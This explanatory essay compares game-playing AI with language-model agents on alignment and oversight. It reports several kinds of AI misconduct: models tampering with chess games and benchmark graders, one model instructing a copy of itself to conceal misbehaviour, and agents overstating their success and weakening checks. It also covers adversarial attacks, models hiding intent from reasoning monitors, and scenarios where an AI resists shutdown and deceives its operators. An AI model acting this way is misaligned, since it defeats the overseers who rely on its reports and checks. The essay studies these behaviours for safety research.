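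quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's choice would win 52% of the time and the professional's 47%, the move scores 95%.

The average quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Professionals also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in their games. Before superhuman Go programs appeared, a move that created a new sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

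The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, where nearly every game has already left known sequences, and found an improvement there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, which a memorised sequence would not cover. These also improved.
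- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had come before 2016. The rise in novelty remained.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, though a move that differs from KataGo's first choice might still be its second choice or come from another program. Copying certainly plays some part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-style program much more often since one became public in 2017.

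The timing alone cannot show that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes stronger evidence from a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. In another study the review cites, gains levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more.

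Even so, human players have not caught up. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human's rating has passed 3,900, which is 1,285 points below AlphaGo Zero's. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind would be expected to win about six games in 10,000. Professionals have learned a great deal from Go systems, but they still could not check those systems' play move by move without another engine.

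### A weak teacher and a strong student

Supervision reverses the roles, because the weaker party has to provide the training signal. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2023)* used small language models in place of human overseers. The researchers trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The stronger model would do no better than the weak one if it merely imitated it, but might do better if it drew on what it had learned before.

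The share of the performance gap recovered measures how much better:

share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is accuracy on a test set, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. The share is 0% if the student only matches its teacher. If the teacher scores 40%, the student scores 52% and the ceiling is 70%, the student recovers 12 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the share is 40%.

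For chess, the researchers trained the weak models on 50,000 puzzles, generated weak labels for another 50,000 and tested on 5,000. The student had to produce the best move, and each weak label was the move to which the teacher assigned the highest probability. The share recovered tended to rise with student size on the language tasks, but on the chess puzzles it fell as the student grew further beyond its teacher. *Explanation, Debate, Align (2024)* reports the same contrast, with the largest students often recovering more than 50% on language tasks. It also reports that a third kind of task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, rarely gave more than 20%.

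The chess result is discouraging for oversight because a large gap between supervisor and system is the case that matters for superhuman systems. But the strong models had seen chess games in their earlier training and did well on the puzzles without any weak labels. Some of the skill a student appears to recover may therefore be skill it could have shown without those labels, and poor labels may even hide that skill.

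None of these models was superhuman at chess. The correct moves came from the puzzle collection, and the strong model was strong only compared with its teacher. The experiment also used a small language model as the teacher in place of a human. A small model makes different mistakes from a person who doesn't understand a position, and it cannot ask the student to explain a move.

Researchers still use chess puzzles to test ways of improving weak supervision. *Trust Functions (2026)* tests a method for learning when to trust a weak teacher's answers, so that the student can train on the better ones. The students are Qwen3 language models with about four or eight billion parameters. Each chess prompt lists the pieces and their squares, and the student must reply with one move. The researchers tried three ways of sampling each model's answers and reported the best result, which probably raises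 every score a little and matters when comparing results across papers. Like OpenAI's students, these models are not superhuman at chess.

### Advisers who lie

All the teachers so far were trying to give good answers. In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a harder case, in which a person plays chess with advice from stronger players, some of whom want them to lose. Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first game. The player faced Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com, with one honest adviser (Zane) and two deceptive ones. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told only the advisers.

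The set-up resembles asking several AI systems for help with a problem too hard for the person asking. The player cannot verify the advice directly and has to judge it by the arguments. The liars have a large advantage, because they can give good advice for most of the game and lie only when a single move could decide it. If a game has five such moments and the player follows the honest adviser with probability 0.8 at each, the chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A player who chose among the three advisers at random each time would have a chance of about 0.4%.

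In the second game, the player was new to chess and faced Komodo 10, which the site rates at about 1400. The honest adviser and a neutral helper both had to spend part of the opening explaining chess notation. This made the experiment harder to interpret, because a player who misreads the advice can lose without being deceived. One participant in the discussion replied that honest advisers would normally clear up such confusion. If the player refused the explanation because they feared a trick, that would also be useful to know.

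Two games with different players, advisers and opponents are only anecdotal evidence, whatever their results. Readers suggested better designs. One was to first measure how well a person can tell a stronger honest engine from a weaker honest one, such as engines rated 2100 and 1800 or 3300 and 2700, and add deception only afterwards. Another was to let each adviser consult an engine a few times, on the theory that detailed advice helps the honest side because invented details are easier to catch. Zane later proposed using separate puzzles instead of whole games, which would give many more decisions per player.

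Chess may also be an unusually hard test for the person being advised. A commenter pointed out that most legal moves in any position are terrible, so a dishonest adviser has many bad moves to choose from and needs a plausible reason for only one of them.

### What Cotra meant by "narrowly superhuman"

The idea of practising oversight on current systems owes much to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which, despite its title, is mostly about general language models. Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it could outperform some group of people at a particular task. Her example was GPT-3, which seemed to have absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but tended to imitate a random internet user when prompted.

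GPT-3 was not narrow or superhuman in the way a chess engine is. One reader objected that it knew more than the average person about almost everything, so its superiority was broad and mild. Another thought the description fitted AlphaGo better. Cotra replied that she meant using some humans to align a model that was better than those humans at the task.

She had considered AlphaGo Zero and set it aside. It probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good, but training on an exact score can bring out its full ability without human judgement. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, where no program can compute the right score and training on human approval may not bring out the model's full ability.

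Her main proposal is called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group train the model as well as the experts would. The experts take no part in the training and only check the result. For health advice, the less capable group might be ordinary users and the experts doctors. One reader suggested that researchers could easily create a less capable group by giving able people too little time or withholding some of the facts.

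One of two serious doubts readers raised was that human feedback rewards answers that look good to the person judging them. The reader who raised it compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, and whose lawyer does not fully know what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries without a good solution. Cotra agreed that rewarding answers for looking good was a major danger, and thought a project that overcame it would be much more impressive than ordinary training on human feedback.

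The other doubt concerned a model that behaves well in training because it knows it is being trained, and turns harmful once it is free. Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed to find this. She expected milder versions to appear first in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, giving researchers time to study them. She also thought methods that worked when the model was slightly worse than the best experts might well keep working when it was slightly better. Sandwiching cannot test whether they would, because no human expert could check the better model's answers.

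### MIRI's comments

Two MIRI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected, and said that MIRI might fund a good enough project itself. But he wanted the work to start elsewhere, because he had more hope in methods that locate knowledge inside a network than in better ways of training the network from outside. He said GPT-3 plainly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He also said that the exact score in Go removes some alignment problems but leaves others, since a system trained hard enough on a correct score might still develop goals of its own. He thought the training method would determine whether that could happen with Go.

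Hubinger preferred looking inside models. He worried that making a model good at a practical task would take effort on details irrelevant to alignment, and he would rather have seen a project to make GPT-3 answer truthfully. Cotra replied that aiming for "honesty" would lead researchers to fix errors people can already spot, but the interesting cases are those where the model knows more than people do. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

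Yudkowsky's most specific warning was against reading too much into a success at sandwiching. The method might work only because the model could not yet represent human psychology in detail, had been under little pressure in training, did not anticipate that experts would check its answers, or was tested in situations that resembled its training. He wanted researchers to list such conditions alongside their results. The conditions about psychology and expert checks would hold automatically in a chess experiment with an engine as the stronger party, but researchers would have to test for them if the adviser were a language model.

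## Which findings have recurred in general models

Narrow systems exploited faulty scores, lost to attackers who knew their weaknesses, and planned ahead without anyone programming them to. Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in language models and the agents built on them. Exploiting faulty scores has recurred most clearly. The evidence on attacks is mixed, and the planning found so far is weaker than in the chess and Sokoban networks.

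### Exploiting the score

AlphaZero can respond to Stockfish only with chess moves, but a language-model agent may also be able to change files on the computer running the game. In 2025, Palisade Research put language models in losing positions against Stockfish. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 tampered with the game in a substantial share of trials. These are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tampered only after a hint that normal play would fail.

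*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* points out that Palisade's design made it impossible to win by playing honestly. The result therefore shows what these models do in that situation, not how often they would cheat in a game they could win honestly. The hint also complicates the comparison between the two groups. The reasoning models may have worked out on their own that they could not win, in which case the groups differ in how well they judged the position rather than in how willing they were to tamper.

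Cheating now also makes it hard to measure what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

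| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 32 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four attempts are excluded. Depending on how cheating is counted, the same ten attempts could put the time horizon below, above or at exactly 32 hours.

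METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat could see that it was not racing. With Sol, the testers had to find the cheating, so they may have undercounted it.

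Unlike the boat, language models can be told not to cheat, but such instructions have not reliably stopped reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reports METR's 2025 results, in which the original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. These models are now old, but Rogero reports that some newer agents also ignore such instructions, even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

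Pan's experiments with small agents suggested that stronger systems exploit a faulty score more effectively. In language models, the trend depends on the test. Rogero cites a study by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally hacked more, except among GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally hacked more, except among Claude models, while on SpecBench they hacked less. Task difficulty may explain some of the conflict, because another benchmark found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. Similarly, in the Palisade result, models tampered in games they were losing. Rogero is more confident that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

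Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Cheating also occurs outside tests. The article cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found high rates of agents exaggerating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases.

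### Attack and defence as models grow

KataGo's strength did not protect it from a much weaker player. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models become harder to attack as they grow. Several of them, including Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, had also worked on the Go attacks at FAR AI.

Most of their experiments used classifiers, language models trained to choose between two answers, such as spam or not spam. The main attack adds ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text. It uses the model's gradients to find tokens that change the model's answer without changing the correct answer. The researchers measured the share of previously correct answers that the attack made wrong. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

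Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size gave no benefit on a task of choosing the longer of two words.

The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacked examples, much as Tseng's team had trained KataGo against its attackers. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation because they use more on each example.

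To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computing an attacker needs to fool the model 2% of the time. For a given model, the results fall roughly on a curve

A = k · Dˢ

where A is the attacker's computing, D is the computing spent on defensive training, and k and s are constants. In every model size on the spam task, s was below 1. Suppose it is 0.6. Doubling D then multiplies A by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so an attacker who also doubles has about a third more computing than necessary. After ten such doublings on each side, the attacker has 16 times as much as necessary.

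Larger models had a higher k, so attackers start at a greater disadvantage. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if they keep increasing both model size and defensive training, but this extrapolates from models that are small by today's standards.

Defences against one attack also transferred only partly to others. After training against attack strings at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their protection when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string appeared at the beginning, though the researchers ran that test only once per model. KataGo's defences had the same weakness.

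The attacks appear to need very different amounts of compute in the two settings. Training the Go adversary took up to 14% of the compute used to train its victim, while an attack on one undefended Pythia model succeeded half the time with a millionth of the model's original training compute. But the Go compute produced a player that can win repeatedly, whereas the Pythia compute produced only one altered text.

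Other studies that Howe and colleagues review also report conflicting results about scale. One found that larger models were generally harder to trick, though it compared only three sizes. Another found that larger models with longer context windows were often easier to attack with a prompt full of examples of bad behaviour. A 2025 study suggests that letting a model compute for longer before answering makes it more robust. Extra search did the same for KataGo, up to a point.

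### Looking ahead in language

A rhyming couplet is a simple test of whether a language model plans. The first line sets the sound that the second must end on, several words before the model gets there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used the method that had revealed look-ahead in Leela's chess network. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, then replaced activations to see whether the rhyme depended on them.

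In larger models, the probes found more information about the rhyme at the line break. In Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, they were 11 percentage points more accurate there than at the next word. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the gap was 38 points. There was also a clear gap in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

For the second test, the researchers used pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They ran each model on the "fright" line but replaced some of its activations with those from the "fear" line. If the swap worked, the second line rhymed with "fear", for instance by ending in "appear". Swapping activations at the rhyme word worked in most models. Swapping them at the line break worked in only one of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme of up to 63% of second lines. Five attention heads carried most of the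 rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break.

The other models can look back at the rhyme word when they reach the end of the second line, so they don't need a plan at the line break. Even in Gemma, the experiment shows only that the model has stored which sound it needs, whereas Leela's activations identified the square where a later move would land. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, and they acknowledge that the stored information might matter only when someone inserts it artificially.

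Language models can also plan in writing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row, on a board of four rows and nine columns where a piece can go on any empty square. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 written reasoning traces, from the 14 models whose complete reasoning was available, into trees of the moves and replies each trace mentioned.

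Averaged over the models, the deepest line in a tree reached only 1.78 turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately, compared with four to six for people playing the same game. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a statistical model fitted to people's moves, not from their written reasoning. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers had controlled for the number of first moves considered.

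Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper moves influenced the choice. They scored each position with a simple function h, which counts rows of pieces that could still become four, and worked backwards through the tree:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (best V among the next positions, for the player to move)

If γ is 1, only the ends of the lines count, and if it is 0, only the position right after the first move counts. Suppose move A scores 3 at once but allows a reply that reduces the score to −5, while move B scores 1 and falls to 0 after the best reply. A player with γ = 1 chooses B, and a player with γ = 0 chooses A. When the researchers fitted γ to the models' actual moves, it was near zero for every model they analysed.

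An experiment on three of the models supports this. Deleting all the reasoning about the chosen move, along with the final conclusion, changed the move in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

The models mostly did not use the look-ahead they wrote out, at least in this game. The deletions do not rule out look-ahead in the activations, since a model that rereads the position might repeat the calculation without writing it down. The study also left out models whose reasoning is available only in summary, including Claude Opus 4.1 and, as a player, GPT-5. Both models are now old.

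In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on tic-tac-toe, and these models also failed to use information they contained. Probes at every layer perfectly distinguished legal boards from boards that cannot occur in a real game, but the models still suggested ordinary moves for both. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. Leela had a similar failure on its forgotten puzzles, though its network clearly used look-ahead on the puzzles it solved.

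### Recognising the test and reasoning about the scorer

Some of the behaviour in general models has no counterpart in the narrow systems. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes inferred that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and then looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to recover the answers and sixteen failures. By contrast, the digital organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested did not need to represent the fact that they were being tested.

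Models also reason about how they will be scored. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, the model explicitly justified its reward hacking in its written reasoning in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

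In an experiment that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program rewarded. They then examined cases where the two conflicted. O3 favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more strongly the further its original training had progressed. The design resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, but o3's proxy concerned the process that trained it.

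Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task. Some experimental evidence links small exploits to worse behaviour. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. A narrow system, such as a mouse that has learned to run to the corner, doesn't have this wider range of behaviour. Training on human feedback removed the behaviour from the model's casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable worked better, though later work found gaps in that remedy too.

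METR (2026) investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that scored them, not to steal the answers.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal such behaviour, but Rogero cites a 2025 study in which training models against a monitor of their reasoning led them to hide their intentions and keep hacking. Selection alone could produce such concealment, as it did with the organisms. METR finds Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

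### The findings side by side

| Finding | Narrow evidence | General evidence | Same or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems exploit a faulty score | The boat circled for points; AlphaEvolve fooled its verifier | Reasoning models tampered with chess games; Sol exploited METR's tests | Same, with far more ways to do it |
| Stronger systems exploit it more | True reward fell for five of nine proxies as networks grew | Benchmarks disagree about frequency, but exploits are more sophisticated | Partly the same |
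| Skill does not bring robustness | Weak players beat KataGo | Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool | Same |
| Defences fail against new attacks | New rings beat every repaired Go program | Training against strings at the end of a text did not protect the beginning | Same, though larger models generalised better |
| Networks look ahead | Leela's network used moves up to about the fifth; Sokoban plans reached about 50 steps | One of 14 models used stored rhyme information at the line break; written look-ahead hardly affected moves in four-in-a-row | Weaker so far |
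| Networks hold information they do not use | Leela's early layers found mates that it did not play | Models encoded rhymes and impossible boards without acting on them | Same |
| Systems recognise a test | None; the digital organisms only reacted to its inputs | Opus 4.6 identified its benchmark and searched for the answers | New |
| Systems reason about the scorer | None | Models wrote justifications for hacks; o3 favoured its grader over users | New |

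## Whether the lessons carry over to general agents

Several failures first seen in games and simulators have since appeared in language models. People mainly disagree about whether the lessons carry over to agents more capable than any that exist. Because no one has observed such agents, both sides have to argue from what they think causes each finding.

### Why the lessons might carry over

AlphaZero, KataGo and the agent that ran past the coin are all neural networks, and training adjusted their parameters in small steps to raise a score. Developers train language-model agents in much the same way, on far more varied data. The chess network in which researchers found look-ahead is a transformer, like language models. If a weakness comes from this way of building systems, language-model agents should have it too.

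KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones is especially informative because two possible explanations don't apply. The network trained on the exact rules of Go, so a badly written score can't be the cause. It also had no information about the people testing it, so deception can't be the cause either. A general agent trained on an imperfect score, with some knowledge of its testers, would face KataGo's difficulty and others.

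Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be one of the easier places to build a robust system. They write that if researchers cannot manage it there, more open-ended applications will probably be harder still. In 2020, a team that included one of the Go researchers trained adversaries against simulated humanoids in two-player contests. The humanoids performed below human level, so limited ability might have explained their weakness, but it does not explain KataGo's, because KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level.

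This inference assumes that Go is the easier case in every important respect, and in some respects it isn't. The attackers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and a single misjudged group can lose a game. A company that runs an AI agent can watch for strange requests, block the people who send them and change the agent the next day. The cause of the ring weakness is also unsettled. It could be deep learning in general, in which case the result applies to nearly every advanced AI system in use, or it could be self-play, in which case the result is weak evidence about models trained on text written by millions of people.

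MIRI's chess example supports a more modest kind of transfer. The employee who defended it in the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals* described it as a reply to people who say that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks, or never pursue one end over a long series of steps. An engine does both, so a system might eventually do both in a domain with many more variables. This argument is about ability and does not predict what such a system would pursue.

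### Why they might not

People often say that humanity must align advanced AI correctly on the “first critical try” because a mistake would be unrecoverable. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties this claim to a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI system has if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying. People are safe until some system has this advantage, because no system could succeed, but afterwards their safety depends on what that system chooses to do.

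AlphaZero is safe because of what it cannot do, so its safety is not evidence about a system that has to be trusted. The same MIRI employee also thought the word "alignment" was not very useful for small, specialised systems, because it can lead people to confuse fundamentally different cases. Developers can check a chess program's few possible outputs, but doing so is not a simpler version of what a general agent would require. This is a fair warning against calling AlphaZero "aligned", but it applies less to the coin experiments, which tested what goal a network learns from a given set of levels, without any claim that the network was safe to trust.

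Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an agent only on safe inputs, where misbehaviour would not be catastrophic. They then have to rely on the agent in situations where it would be. Carlsmith lists five difficulties that make this leap harder, and experiments with narrow systems have reproduced four of them:

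- Developers may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs. Human evaluators approved of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away, as happened with KataGo's rings.
- They may lack the inputs they need, such as levels in which the coin is somewhere else.
- They may be unable to read what the network computes.
- The agent may actively work against their safety efforts. No game program has done this.

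Carlsmith considers the last possibility particularly important, because such an agent could fool the tests.

Nate Soares, of MIRI, thinks the problem goes deeper than agents fooling tests. He argues that an AI system's capabilities will eventually generalise much further than its alignment. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end. Humans later learned to reason abstractly and became capable enough to reach the moon, but they still wanted food and sex for their own sake, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

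Soares explains the difference by how strongly training pushes a system towards each property. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because accurate thinking has a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic does. That structure doesn't determine what goals the thinking serves, and nothing comparable pushes a system's objectives towards those its designers prefer.

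Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains an AI system in video games and simulated environments. The system pursues objectives described in English, lets designated characters remove it from games, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, a change Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful, because surviving helps with almost any objective. If Soares is right, years of success in games would not rule out this outcome.

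Soares says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it, and the evolutionary analogy rests on one case. Some people object that natural selection did not optimise very intelligently. Soares concedes that humans have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they train AI. He also acknowledges that, inconveniently, people have already seen most of the early evidence he expects, so sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late.

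The coin agent is a small parallel, since it could still jump over obstacles in new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. But it had learned the wrong goal from the beginning, and moving the coin revealed this. Soares expects a system that would pass such a test and fail later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, grants that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. He worries about the later point at which a mistake would kill everyone and leave nobody to correct it. Carlsmith replies that people who must succeed on the first try can still learn beforehand. The first moon landing succeeded because engineers had worked in less dangerous settings that resembled it closely enough. The disagreement over transfer is therefore about how closely weaker systems resemble the dangerous ones, which can vary from one finding to another.

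### Keeping systems narrow on purpose

If game programs are safe because they are confined, developers might confine useful systems as well. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* proposes something similar, though it restricts a system's goals more than its subject matter. It counts winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program as short-term goals, because people can judge each result on its own merits. Its long-term goals include running a company for a decade and taking over the world.

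Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a powerful AI system with long-term goals, but they argue that it would have to defeat people assisted by powerful short-term systems, and that its advantage over them would be small. Events become less predictable the further ahead one looks, as in weather forecasting, so extra intelligence eventually adds little to long-range strategy.

They also expect long-term goals to be hard to train directly. As an invented example, suppose a reward comes only at the end of a task and each step carries a 5% chance of a dead end. A system reaches the reward of a ten-step task 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. For a hundred steps the figure is 0.6%, so the system has almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero avoided much of this problem because chess allows few legal moves and a program can return to any earlier position. Real-world actions usually can't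 be undone that way.

Training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident. In an example from Barak and Edelman, an AI programmer earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, and once in use it also writes the tests for its future code. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward now, and pass easily from then on. They argue that it would not, because training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded it for doing worse on one task to do better on later ones.

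That answer assumes developers never use later consequences to correct the system, but in practice they would want to. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate versions of an AI programmer. 600 never tamper with their tests, 380 tamper whenever it helps today, and 20 tamper only when nobody will find out. An audit some weeks later catches the 380, and the company discards them. The audit does a lot of good, since the hidden tamperers rise only from 2% to 3.2% of the candidates. But every remaining tamperer takes later audits into account, so its horizon is longer than that of the tasks it was trained on. The numbers are invented, and a real audit might also catch the 20.

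Useful work may also be hard to limit to short tasks. A commenter on the essay objected that science depends on long-term programmes, such as Richard Hamilton's approach to the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually turned into a proof. In the discussion of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, one participant doubted that anyone could keep an AI scientist optimising only inside a safe domain, as a chess program does, because science is usually a real-world task. Another replied that an assistant could work on theory without automating the real-world parts. Confinement may still not be enough, because stopping other people from deploying misaligned AI seems to require powerful aligned AI, as the report behind that post, *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), argues.

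Theorem provers are the most promising compromise. *Chess bots do not have goals* suggests using one to work on the alignment of more general agents. A proof is self-contained, and a simple program can check it. A prover would help only with the parts of alignment that someone can state as a theorem, and it would have to stay narrow despite commercial pressure. The MIRI employee points out that there is already a huge market for virtual environments for training AI systems, and each new environment makes the training less narrow.

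### What a success and a failure are worth

Suppose a researcher first tests a training method on a game program to learn whether the method will keep a general agent behaving as intended. Before the test, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the method works on general agents (all the probabilities here are invented). She sees a 20% chance that it has an ordinary flaw, such as relying on too little varied data, which would usually show up in the game program too. She sees a 30% chance that it has a flaw that matters only when a system has a model of its overseers.

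If the method works on general agents, she expects it to succeed on the game program 90% of the time. If it has the ordinary flaw, she expects success only 10% of the time. If its flaw requires a model of the overseer, she again expects 90%, because the game program has no such model. The probability of a success is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.74

and the probability that the method works on general agents, given a success, is 0.45/0.74, or about 61%. Given a failure, it is 0.05/0.26, or about 19%. The success raises her confidence by 11 points, and the failure lowers it by 31.

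Repeating the test does not help much. Each further success makes the ordinary flaw less likely, but does not distinguish a method that works from one that fails only against an agent that models its overseers. Her confidence cannot exceed 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, however many independent successes she collects. To go higher, she would have to test a system that models its overseers.

We can think of people who disagree about transfer as starting with different numbers. All three researchers in the table start with 50% confidence in the method and use the same success rates.

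| Chance of an ordinary flaw | Chance of a flaw that needs a model of the overseer | Confidence after one success | After one failure | Limit after many successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 83% | 11% | 91% |
| 20% | 30% | 61% | 19% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 45% | 52% | 36% | 53% |

A researcher who thinks nearly every serious flaw is ordinary should find a success in a game quite reassuring, while someone with Soares's view should find it barely reassuring. A failure would also change the second person's views less, because they think few ordinary flaws are left to find in the game. So the two can agree on every experimental result and still draw different conclusions.

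In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger reaches a similar judgement about alignment in general. He thinks the problem could still be about as hard as the Apollo programme, and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out.

Whatever these probabilities are, the boat in the lagoon shows that a system can exploit a faulty score without any model of OpenAI's researchers. A general agent that exploits its score therefore need not be scheming. But failures in narrow systems can overstate the danger. The boat's reward was its only information about what people wanted, whereas a language model has learned from text that races are meant to be finished. That knowledge may not prevent the failure, since some language models cheat after being told not to.

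### Sorting the findings by what they depend on

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* connects safety concerns to properties of the system, such as whether its actions can change its own code or the program that generates its reward. The findings from narrow systems can be sorted similarly, by what each one requires.

| What the finding depends on | Examples | What to expect of general agents |
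|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | The boat's lagoon, box surfing, AlphaEvolve's loopholes | The same failure, with more ways to produce it |
| Limited training data | The coin, the cheese in the corner, the altered proteins | The same kind of failure wherever use differs from training |
| Self-play | Possibly KataGo's rings; Ataraxos's search fitting its own network | A similar failure in agents trained mainly against copies of themselves |
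| A model of the overseer | None | Game programs cannot tell |

The lesson about optimisation pressure is the most likely to carry over to general agents, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to find flaws in the score whether it is steering a boat or writing software. Developers of general agents should therefore assume that the search will find a flaw, and work on the score and the program that checks it. Limiting the pressure can also mean missing good solutions, since stronger search produced AlphaGo's best moves.

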